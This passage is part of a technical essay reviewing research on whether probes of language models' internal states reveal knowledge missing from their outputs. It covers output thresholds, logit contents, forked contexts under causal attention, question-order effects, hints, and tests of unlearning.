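The model computes its answer from its internal states in a series of steps, each of which can lose information about the question but can't add any. With enough training data, a probe on the internal states should therefore do at least as well as someone who sees only the answers. It is unsurprising that the probe does better, so it is more useful to find out which step loses the information.

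Some of what a model knows is lost when its output probabilities are turned into an answer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a test in which three models received many false statements about certain facts. Llama then made 17 false assertions in answer to one question about a city. In ten of them, it gave the true answer a higher score than the false one. The same happened once with Qwen and five times with Gemma. In these cases, anyone who could see the probabilities could tell that the model favoured the true answer, without using a probe.

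### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a much larger loss at that step. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its internal states, tested on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

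The model's output logits also carried information about whether a conclusion was valid, so this is not a clear case of hidden knowledge. The margin between the YES and NO logits alone had an AUROC of 0.887, meaning that valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and here it always was, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. For example, if a valid conclusion had a margin of 4 and an invalid one had a margin of 2, the model would answer YES to both.

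The errors therefore come from the threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold, of about 2.9, on 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81%, and this required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 82%, but barely changed the margin's AUROC, from 0.880 to 0.893.

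Knowledge that the model held internally but did not express in its output would give a different pattern, in which the probe's AUROC was high but the margin's was near 0.5, and no choice of threshold would help. If both were near 0.5, a linear probe would have found no knowledge that better access could recover. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with the margin because the comparison shows which of these problems a model has.

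The comparison also has to use the same measure for the model's answers and the probe. The model's 50% accuracy is not comparable with the probe's AUROC of 0.964, because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. The model's AUROC was 0.887. With a suitable threshold for each, accuracy was 81% for the model and 90% for the probe.

Even before it was trained to please people, the model tended to say YES despite internal evidence for NO. That earlier version had a margin AUROC of 0.91 and an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

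### What the margin leaves out

The rest of the gap is real, though mostly small. The probe reached 0.989 and the margin 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model of the same family, compared with 0.989 and 0.980 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe was right on 63% of them.

The gap between the probe and the model's margin was largest on a task about an ant moving around a grid, in which the model had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. For the smallest model, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 after two or three moves, and the probe had 0.704. After four to six moves, these fell to 0.538 and 0.581, both close to chance. The wrong positions were as plausible as the right ones, so neither score could rely on how a statement sounded. The model's internal states contained a partial result that the margin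 mostly did not reflect, but 0.704 is a weak signal.

Two other failures need different fixes. When it could write freely, the 8-billion model scored 85%, below the 4-billion model's 93%, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94%. When the researchers told the 4-billion model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. No threshold can fix a ranking that is almost entirely reversed, but the information was still in the output, and anyone who noticed the reversal could flip the ranking and get 0.97.

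Villuri and colleagues studied small models on artificial puzzles, and they do not claim that thresholds explain all hidden knowledge. A bad threshold could not have produced the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because $K$ depends only on how the candidates for each question are ranked, and adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves that ranking unchanged. A different objection to Gekhman and colleagues' result is that some other output score would have ranked the candidates better than the ones they used.

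Researchers can also test how much internal states add to the information in a model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to a set of output signals raised the AUROC for detecting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether certain identifiers existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, although the probe alone did better there than on the multiple-choice questions. The output signals were already close to perfect on that task, so the probe's high score was a poor measure of how much it added.

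When a model writes a longer answer, visible features of the text can reveal errors better than a probe of its internal states. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, and trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.947, compared with at most 0.837 for a probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, so many of the errors were obvious from the text.

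### How much the full logits contain

A margin uses only two logits, but a model produces one for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured what information the others contain. They gave a picture of several coloured objects to three models that accept images, and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a cylinder in the image?" They then trained linear probes to predict details of the picture from different numbers of logits and from the models' internal states.

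The table shows how accurately these probes identify the object's colour. There were eight colours, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.12.

| What the probe could use | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| About 70 to 80 of the highest logits | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Internal states at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

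The two answer logits contained almost nothing about colour, while fewer than a hundred logits contained nearly as much as the internal states. Some questions mentioned the colour, which makes it easier to recover, so Fedzechkina and colleagues also looked separately at properties the question did not mention. Probes still predicted those well above chance, though less accurately. The logits preserved less of the information about other objects. Estimates of the number of other objects were off by about 1.2 on average with the larger set of logits, and by 0.6 to 0.7 with the internal states. Many companies show customers only the top 20 logits for each token. With that restriction, the best accuracies for colour were between 0.36 and 0.56.

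There is a mathematical reason to expect so much in the logits. A model computes them by multiplying its final internal state $h$ by a matrix $U$ with one row for every token, so $z = Uh$. If a linear probe on the full logits has weights $v$, its score is

$$v \cdot z = v \cdot (Uh) = (U^{\top} v) \cdot h,$$

which is the score of a linear probe on the final state. As there are far more tokens than numbers in the state, the reverse normally holds too, and any linear probe on the final state has an equivalent on the logits. Whatever such a probe finds in the final state is therefore also in the full logits. To find something the full logits do not contain, a researcher has to look at an earlier layer or another position in the text.

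The definition of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* is stricter than the experiment that tested it. Read literally, the definition counts a classifier trained on all the token probabilities as an external score, but Gekhman and colleagues did not use one. A defender could reply that nobody would call a slight rise in the scores of unrelated words an expression of knowledge. That is reasonable, but it limits the claim to what the model puts into its answers, and the information may still be visible to anyone who can see its logits.

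### Comparisons with the written answer alone

Some of the largest reported gaps come from comparing a probe only with the model's written answers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" The models were right 50% to 70% of the time. Linear probes on their internal states identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

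The probes show that the models' states contain the comparison, but it is less clear whether their outputs do too. Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the two numbers were, and scored 51% and 50%. This is very similar to a model that always answers YES. One could check this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two numbers, correcting for its preference for the second, and seeing whether the remaining difference depends on their size. The paper mainly compares the probes with the written answers, so it doesn't establish whether the output probabilities contain the comparison.

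Yuchi and colleagues also trained the models on the task, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. This shows that much of the original gap arose because the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the models had seen one worked example in their prompts. Training changes a model, so the result doesn't prove that the right ranking was already in the logits.

The same problem affects *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which reports that a linear model trained on a language model's internal states, using a few dozen labelled examples, often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's written answers do. A researcher could also use those examples to correct the written answers, for instance if the answers are consistently 20% too low. The linear model kept its advantage when the labels came from other statistics, but a researcher could use those labels to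 correct the written answers too.

### A paper that changed its conclusion

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) answers the question in its title with "Mostly Not". Another version of the paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

The method is much the same in both. The researchers take 50 questions with known answers, save the model's internal states for correct and incorrect answers, and subtract the average incorrect state from the average correct one to get a direction. They score each new answer by how far its state lies along that direction and choose the answer with the highest score.

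One version covers five models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, choosing answers by the direction raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 29% to 80%. The researchers concluded that the models had the right answers internally but failed to output them.

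The other version, under the present title, covers twelve models. On ARC-Challenge and two similar question sets, the direction did worse than the best output score in all 36 combinations of model and question set, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. The paper's listing still describes it as a first version, dated 6 October 2026, so it doesn't show which version came later. The twelve-model version very probably did, since it repeats the other version's comparison and adds the one that overturned that result.

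The way of scoring the output changed. The five-model version used what *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring, in which the researcher puts each option after the question separately and takes the one with the highest log-probability. The options never appear together, and a correct answer can lose because its wording is unusual, as "Mary Ann Evans" did in the example above. In lettered scoring, the researcher lists the options as A, B, C and D and takes the letter with the highest probability. The direction still did better than cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 combinations, but it did worse than lettered scoring in all 36. The earlier measurements were sound, but they showed only that the internal states did better than one weak way of reading the output.

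Lettered scoring lets the model compare the options, while the direction scores each answer separately. That advantage would matter if the two were being compared as methods of answering questions, but the claim here was that the model's output fails to express what the model knows. A single format in which the output does express it is enough to refute that claim.

TruthfulQA remains an exception. The direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction calculated from the answers alone was 96% as accurate, and it also worked on ordinary true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that most of the advantage comes from information about truth in the answer's text, which the outputs of larger models come to match. The advantage had disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B.

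P(True), the strongest output score in *Inside-Out*, can also be a weak baseline if a researcher reads the token probabilities at the wrong place. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a software library that calculates P(True) from the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Where the library read these probabilities, three Qwen3 models typically gave the two tokens a combined probability of less than one in ten million. The resulting score was no better than chance at predicting which of the models' answers to exam questions were right, and worse than chance on trivia. When the researchers changed the prompt to make the models choose between A and B, the models gave those letters over 99.9% of the probability, and the AUROC on the exam questions rose by 0.13.

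This does not seem to have happened in *Inside-Out*, since Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.98 in the Volvo example. But the models there judged each candidate separately, as in cloze scoring. A test closer to $K$ would show the model a correct and a wrong answer together, ask which is right, and repeat the question with the order reversed. Nobody knows how much of the 40% gap would remain under that test.

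### Which output score a probe has to beat

To support a claim of hidden knowledge, a probe must beat the best method that uses only the model's output, on the same questions, by the same measure and with the same labelled examples. For yes-no questions, the output methods tested should include at least the margin between "yes" and "no", with a fitted threshold if the measure is accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, they should include the probabilities of the option letters when the model can see all the options. For open questions, they should include the probability of each candidate answer, P(True), and a classifier that sees only the written answer. In every case, the researcher should check that the tokens being compared hold most of the probability at the position where they are read.

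The claim should then go no further than the strongest output score that the probe has beaten:

| The probe beats | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| The written answers only | The model's answers leave out something that its states contain; its probabilities may still show it |
| The best score from the answers' probabilities | The knowledge is hidden from anyone who sees only how likely each answer is |
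| A classifier trained on the full logits as well | The knowledge is in the internal states, and the same kind of classifier cannot recover it from the output |

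## Placing the question so that it does not change the state being measured

The comparisons so far dealt with one question at a time. To add up the answers to several questions, a researcher needs cue independence, meaning that the question asked does not change the state being measured. Sperling's data could not establish this. For most language models, a short proof shows that a question placed after the text does not change the model's internal states for that text.

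### Why a later question leaves earlier states unchanged

Let $h_t^{\ell}$ be the state at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Before the first layer, $h_t^{0}$ depends only on the token $x_t$ and its position. Each layer then computes

$$h_t^{\ell} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\big),$$

using the states at position $t$ and earlier, never later ones. Engineers call this causal attention. Suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ the states at positions 1 to $t$ depend only on the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$. Then $h_t^{\ell}$ also depends only on those tokens. The supposition is true before the first layer, so it is true after every layer.

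Now take a passage $P$ of $n$ tokens and put a question $q$ after it, or a different question $q'$. For every position $t \le n$ and every layer,

$$h_t^{\ell}(P\,q) = h_t^{\ell}(P\,q') = h_t^{\ell}(P).$$

The passage's states are the same whichever question follows, and the same if none does.

At every position, each layer of a language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions read through attention. When many requests begin with the same text, companies that run these models can save money by computing the vectors for that text once and reusing them. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports that reusing them for a shared opening gives exactly the same output tokens as starting afresh, with 9 to 50 times less computation on the model Qwen3-4B. A researcher can use the same method for measurement by saving the passage's states, making several copies, and putting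 a different question to each copy, which is called a forked context.

The proof fails if the model reads in both directions. *Bongard* (2026) describes a system in which an encoder reads a text and a decoder then answers many questions about it in parallel. When the encoder reads only the text, reordering, deleting or adding other questions does not change an answer. In later stages of training, the encoder reads the text followed by the questions, so that it can focus on what is relevant to them. The encoded text then depends on the questions even though they come last, so each answer is no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the other questions change.

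Shortcuts in storing the states can also break the equality. Compressing the states makes them inexact, as *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* points out. So does reusing a passage's states after a different opening, since they depend partly on the opening. *KVShareArena* (2026) covers methods for repairing reused states and notes that reuse is lossless only when the preceding text is the same. To check the equality, the researcher runs the model on the passage twice, followed each time by a different, unrelated question, and compares the states at every passage position. They should agree apart from rounding.

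### What the model works out after the question arrives

The states that produce the answer come after the question and depend on it. If $S$ is all the saved states of the passage and $q$ is the question, the answer is some function $F(S, q)$. The forked contexts hold $S$ fixed while $q$ varies, so their combined answers measure what the model can derive from $S$, which may be much more than $S$ already explicitly represented.

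Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a large difference between the two. Their passages list the contents of seven boxes and then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. A model might keep an up-to-date record of all seven boxes as it reads, or it might collect the relevant information only after the question names a box.

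The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's states at the final "the". One set predicted where each object was, regardless of which box the question named. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question named. These were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes could also detect which objects the text had mentioned. The model apparently tracked the objects without grouping them by box, then identified which were in one box when the question named it.

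A researcher who asked about each box in a separate fork of the context could thus assemble a nearly complete inventory, although no single state seems to have contained one. The assembled inventory does not by itself show that any single state did. The failure of linear probes to find such an inventory does not prove it was absent, because they can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

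In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the same difference for the spelling of single words, in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first put each word into a sentence containing no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and probed the states at the word itself. Then they asked a question, such as what the word's last letter is, and probed the state from which the model would answer. They scored each probe by how far it beat a predictor given only simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains.

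Probes at the word could read its first and last letters in all 16 models, with no question asked. Word length became readable only after the question. At the word, the length probe beat the simple predictor by only 0.003. At the answer position, after the question and three worked examples, it beat the predictor by 0.383.

Asking the question could raise the score even for the last letter. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the answer position scored 0.434 above the simple predictor, compared with 0.344 at the word. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the answer position scored lower, at 0.257 compared with 0.307. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether large models compute something new at the answer position, combine information from several tokens, or only make existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

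### What models compute before anyone asks

How much a passage's states encode in advance depends on how much the model prepares for later text. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token at every position. Since later positions read earlier states, training can also lead early states to hold information that helps only with later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called this pre-caching. Under their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", early states are useful later because the features that help predict the next token happen to help with later tokens too.

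To tell the two apart, they trained models in which errors at later positions could not adjust how the model computed earlier states, so training did not reward pre-caching. With the GPT-2 architecture, such a model reached a prediction loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for ordinary training (lower is better). A model that could not read earlier positions reached only 5.33. The model trained without a reward for pre-caching therefore kept nearly all the benefit of reading earlier text. The gap between it and ordinary training widened in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

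Later work makes preparation look more important for some tasks. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger gap, 3.29 compared with 2.53. Probes for parts of speech worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple grammar did not need pre-caching. They also trained a model on transcripts of Othello games. Probes recovered the whole board from its states better than chance, but they recovered the squares that affect the next legal move better than the rest. A fact that matters only if someone asks about it later is like those other squares, so probes may recover it less well too.

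Later words can be predictable from a state even if the model did not prepare them. In the language model Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later tokens contributed less to such predictions than features serving the next token. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead. Hanna and Ameisen therefore intervened on the states in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Among Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar planned words made "an" less likely.

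*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found little planning over longer distances. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it, although Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing so with the word "rabbit".

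Almost all of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and both the pre-caching gap and the planning grew with model size. A current model may therefore work out some answers before the question comes. To test this, an evaluator can probe the end of the passage before asking any question, then compare the result with the answers from the forked contexts.

### Twelve facts asked about in two ways

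Suppose a passage about a ship contains twelve facts, four each about the crew, the cargo and the route. A researcher wants to know how many the model can report, and asks for one group at a time. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Facts reported in separate forked contexts | Facts reported in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Crew, asked first in the conversation | 4 | 4 |
| Cargo, asked second | 3 | 4 |
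| Route, asked third | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The totals agree, but they are made up of different facts. When the researcher asked the cargo question in its own forked context, the model listed wine, salt and wool but left out the cork. In the conversation, the model had just said, in answer to the crew question, that the carpenter slept beside the cork. With the word "cork" already in its context, the model listed all four goods, but it wrongly added that the wine was for Genoa. When the researcher then asked about the route, the model named Genoa and left out Naples.

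With $r$ for the number of facts reported, $q_1, q_2, q_3$ for the questions and $a_1, a_2$ for the answers, the two totals are

$$r(P, q_1) + r(P, q_2) + r(P, q_3)$$

and

$$r(P, q_1) + r(P, q_1, a_1, q_2) + r(P, q_1, a_1, q_2, a_2, q_3).$$

The passage's states are identical whether the questions are asked separately or in one conversation, because every question comes after the passage. In the conversation, the model can also draw on the earlier questions and answers as extra cues when it answers the second and third questions, so only the first terms have to match.

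Asking the questions in every possible order tests for order effects. Three questions have six possible orders, and each question comes first in two of them. Asking a question first is the same measurement as asking it in a forked context. If the answers to a question when it comes second or third differ from its answers when it comes first by more than repeated sampling would explain, the earlier exchanges are affecting those answers.

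The forked total of 11 would establish that each of the eleven facts can be derived from the same fixed states. The model need not have listed the facts anywhere before the questions came, and whether it can use all eleven together needs a separate test.

### How earlier answers shift later ones

A model's answer to one question can strongly affect its answer to the next, in a direction that is hard to predict. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote six yes-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. For each of 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, he inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first and measured the effect on the second. The two conversations differed only in that token, so it caused any difference in the second answer.

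The inserted answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-0.6B's second answer always moved towards the first, but in one version of Qwen3-4B this happened for only 12% of pairs. That share rose to 81% when Armstrong told the Qwen3-4B model to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. Because rewording the instructions can reverse the effect, no general correction for order could work.

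Armstrong could remove most of the influence by deleting one direction from the models' internal states, but in some models this also changed the answers to questions asked on their own. Forking avoids the influence without changing the model. Armstrong asked for judgements and supplied the first answers himself, so the effect may be larger or smaller for facts recalled from a passage. Question order also matters in ordinary surveys of models. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) simulated an opinion survey about affordable housing and found that changing the question order shifted the estimates for all four models tested.

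### A question placed before the passage

If the question comes first, the proof no longer applies, because every state in the passage can depend on the question. Two questions may then produce different states from the same passage.

To see whether they do, researchers at Anthropic used the Jacobian lens, which they define in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens uses the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$, which describes how small changes to the state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affect the final-layer state at the same or a later position $t'$. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state relative to a tiny change in one number of the earlier state.

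In a single text, the Jacobian mixes a general disposition to say a word with whatever the model is doing in that text. The researchers therefore averaged it over positions, over all later positions and over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by that matrix and then treats the result as if it were a final state:

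$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. $U$ produces logits and softmax converts them to probabilities, as at the end of an ordinary run. The highest-scoring words are those the state disposes the model to say. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, but it can only list words that are single tokens.

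In the paired-question experiment, the researchers asked a Claude model either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as the next word's part of speech, and then gave it the same short passage. They looked for the property's name among the top lens words at every position in the passage. The passage was the same both times, so only the question could explain a difference.

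In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the word itself, the model output "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked for the part of speech, the model output "adjective", and words related to "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions. In another passage, "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about when the events took place, although the model's next-word prediction had still fit the past tense. The model used the relevant property in both passages, but the word for it appeared in the lens only when the question was about that property.

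Adding the two lens readings together would describe a state that never occurred, in which the model was predicting the next word with "adjective" on its list. Phillips raised the same worry about adding up Sperling's rows. In the model, researchers could observe the cue's effect. However, the published cases are individual examples, and a word missing from the top of the list may still be present in the state to some degree. The same paper also reports that mentioning a concept can make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it does, so a question that names its own answer is a particularly poor cue to place first.

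Acharya and colleagues found that their smaller models were less sensitive to an earlier question. In a preregistered test, placing a question before a word affected a probe's accuracy in reading the word's letters no more than an arbitrary change to the opening did. Replacing "The word" with "In the word", for example, shifted accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05. These results are compatible with the Claude experiment, because a letter probe tests for a property of the word, whereas the lens tests for a word that the model is disposed to output. The effect of an earlier question therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of readout.

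Evaluators sometimes have good reason to put the question first, for example to learn what is active in a model while it processes a text for a given task. The question is then part of the condition being studied, so measurements taken with different questions belong to different conditions.

### Accuracy with the question before or after

Putting the question last can also make models more accurate. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a text, using four datasets. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the text came first and 54.5% when the question and options came first. With the options first, accuracy was about the same as when the researchers left out the text.

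Causal attention explains most of this gap. When the options come before the text, their states cannot contain anything from it, so the model has to compare the options with the evidence in a single step at the end. Repeating the options after the text raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. When Ok and Lee put the text first but stopped the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Models that read in both directions showed almost no gap.

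Models can also answer less accurately when they read a passage before the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time, and 97% of the time when the whole prompt appeared twice, so that the list also came after the question. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition gave 47 significant improvements and no significant losses. It made little difference when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

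A wrong answer to a question placed last may mean only that the model needed to process the passage again after the question. A researcher can repeat the passage after the question in each forked context without changing the first copy's states. The second copy's states depend on the question, so only the first copy's states are comparable across questions.

### When reports from separate cues may be added

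1. Use a model with causal attention throughout. If any part of it reads the passage and the question in both directions, separate questions do not share the same passage states.
2. Keep everything before the question identical, including the system prompt. Compare the tokens as well as the words, since the end of the passage can merge with the start of the question into a single token.
3. Put each question after the passage, in its own copy, with no earlier questions or answers.
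4. Run two of the questions and compare the saved states at every passage position. Differences larger than rounding mean that something in the set-up has broken the equality.
5. Read probes and lenses only at positions before the question. A reading at the question or in the answer belongs to that question alone.
6. Make sure the question does not contain or give away the facts it asks for.
7. Count each fact once, even if it turns up under two questions.
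8. Describe the total as the number of facts the model can derive from the passage when asked about each group separately. To claim that the facts were already spelled out, probe for them at the end of the passage, before any question.

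## Checking whether a hint reveals knowledge or supplies it

A hint can make a question easier without stating the answer. When Xia and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B that the target word began with "u", the hint ruled out "isolationism" and thousands of other words. Every cue narrows the possible answers to some degree, so a correct answer may come partly from the cue.

### Multiple choice and the correction for guessing

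The commonest hint is a list of options. A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction supposes that the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If $p$ is the observed score and $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess, then

$$p = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

A score of 70% with four options gives $(0.70-0.25)/0.75 = 0.60$, so the model knows 60% of the answers.

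Models often do better than guessing uniformly at random. Suppose this model can rule out two options whenever it does not know the answer, perhaps because one date falls in the wrong century and another precedes the person's birth. It then guesses right half the time, so $c$ is 0.5 and the same score of 70% means it knows only 40% of the answers.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, with four-option questions about events after the models' cutoff in March 2025. They kept only the questions that three sizes of OLMo 2 had answered wrongly in all 11 attempts without options. Given the options, the largest model chose correctly about 44% of the time. Under the usual correction for guessing, that score would imply that the model knew a quarter of these events, even though all of them happened after its training.

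Xia and colleagues estimated $c$ by replacing the right answer with a decoy, a real word that nearly fits the definition but is not an acceptable answer. Models consistently chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. With the right answer restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Even this margin may overstate what the models know about the particular word. The right answer fits the definition better than the decoy, so a model that simply picked the best fit would also prefer it.

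### What a first letter brings out

Xia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a test without options, in which the model must produce the word itself. Their dataset pairs 2,406 dictionary definitions with the words they define, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They removed proper nouns and any definition that contained a form of the word it defined, and paraphrased the rest so that prompts would not repeat the dictionary. They tested four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

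A word counted as a failure only if the model did not give it, or an acceptable synonym, in any of 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. But a model may still produce a word after failing 21 times. If it gives a word in 10% of its samples, there is a 12% chance that the word will not appear in 20 samples. Some words will therefore appear on another try without a hint, and comparing the hinted answers with zero would wrongly credit those words to the hint. To avoid this, Xia and colleagues ran the original prompt again, with 20 new samples, and used that retry as the baseline.

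| What the model received | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Before rounding, the correct hint raised production by 50.3 percentage points in English and 29.8 in Chinese. The rise was clear for every model in both languages. The wrong hint lowered production, which shows that the effect depends on the letter and not just on having a hint. The wrong hint would make a poor baseline, though, because it steers the model away from the right word, so comparing against it would exaggerate how much the correct letter helps.

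A majority of three annotators judged that 330 of the failed English words were the only answer to their definitions. The rise on these words was 50.5 points, so the letter did more than help models choose between several good answers. With the hint, models also produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise among four options, so failing a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a word is absent from the model.

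### Retrieval or a narrower search

The letter could help a model retrieve a word it already associates with the definition. It could also help the model search, by limiting its guesses to words that start with "u" until one fits. Search alone can produce a very large gain when one correct answer in 20 samples counts as success. A model that guesses evenly among 100 candidates has about an 18% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 20 tries. If a letter cuts the candidates to ten, the chance rises to about 88%.

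Xia and colleagues ran two controls on four of their models. In one, they wrote definitions for invented words and gave the models each word's first letter or character. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they were not assembling strings of letters to suit the prompt. A search through real words would also have failed, so this control does not rule one out.

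In the other control, the hint was the first letter of a decoy. The models produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of the English items, whereas they produced the answer for 53% to 73% of the same items when given its first letter. When both were scored equally strictly, the models produced the answer 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese. Again, a search would favour the answer because it fits better than the decoy.

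The most informative comparison uses only answers and decoys that fit the definition equally well. In English, the answers still led by 28.9 points, but this estimate comes from 44 items and has a 95% interval from 8 to 48. In Chinese, the lead was 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Xia and colleagues accept that their controls cannot separate retrieval from constrained search.

The risk that a hint supplies the answer is smaller for words than for many other facts. If a model is given a definition and told that the word starts with "u", it has to know what "unilateralism" means to recognize that it fits. But a hint that someone's birth year begins with 198 leaves only ten candidates, and a model can guess the right one without knowing anything about the person.

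### Retraining a model that has unlearned something

A hint can also come through training. Unlearning methods try to make a model forget chosen facts, such as those useful for building a biological weapon, and keep the rest. The model then answers questions about the chosen facts badly, but they may still be in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining such models on some of the forgotten facts and asking about the others. If unlearning only taught a model to suppress the facts, retraining it on some of them may make it stop suppressing the others.

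They define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the model's weights should be the same as they would have been had the true year been 1949, apart from random variation in training. With $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, this means

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other.

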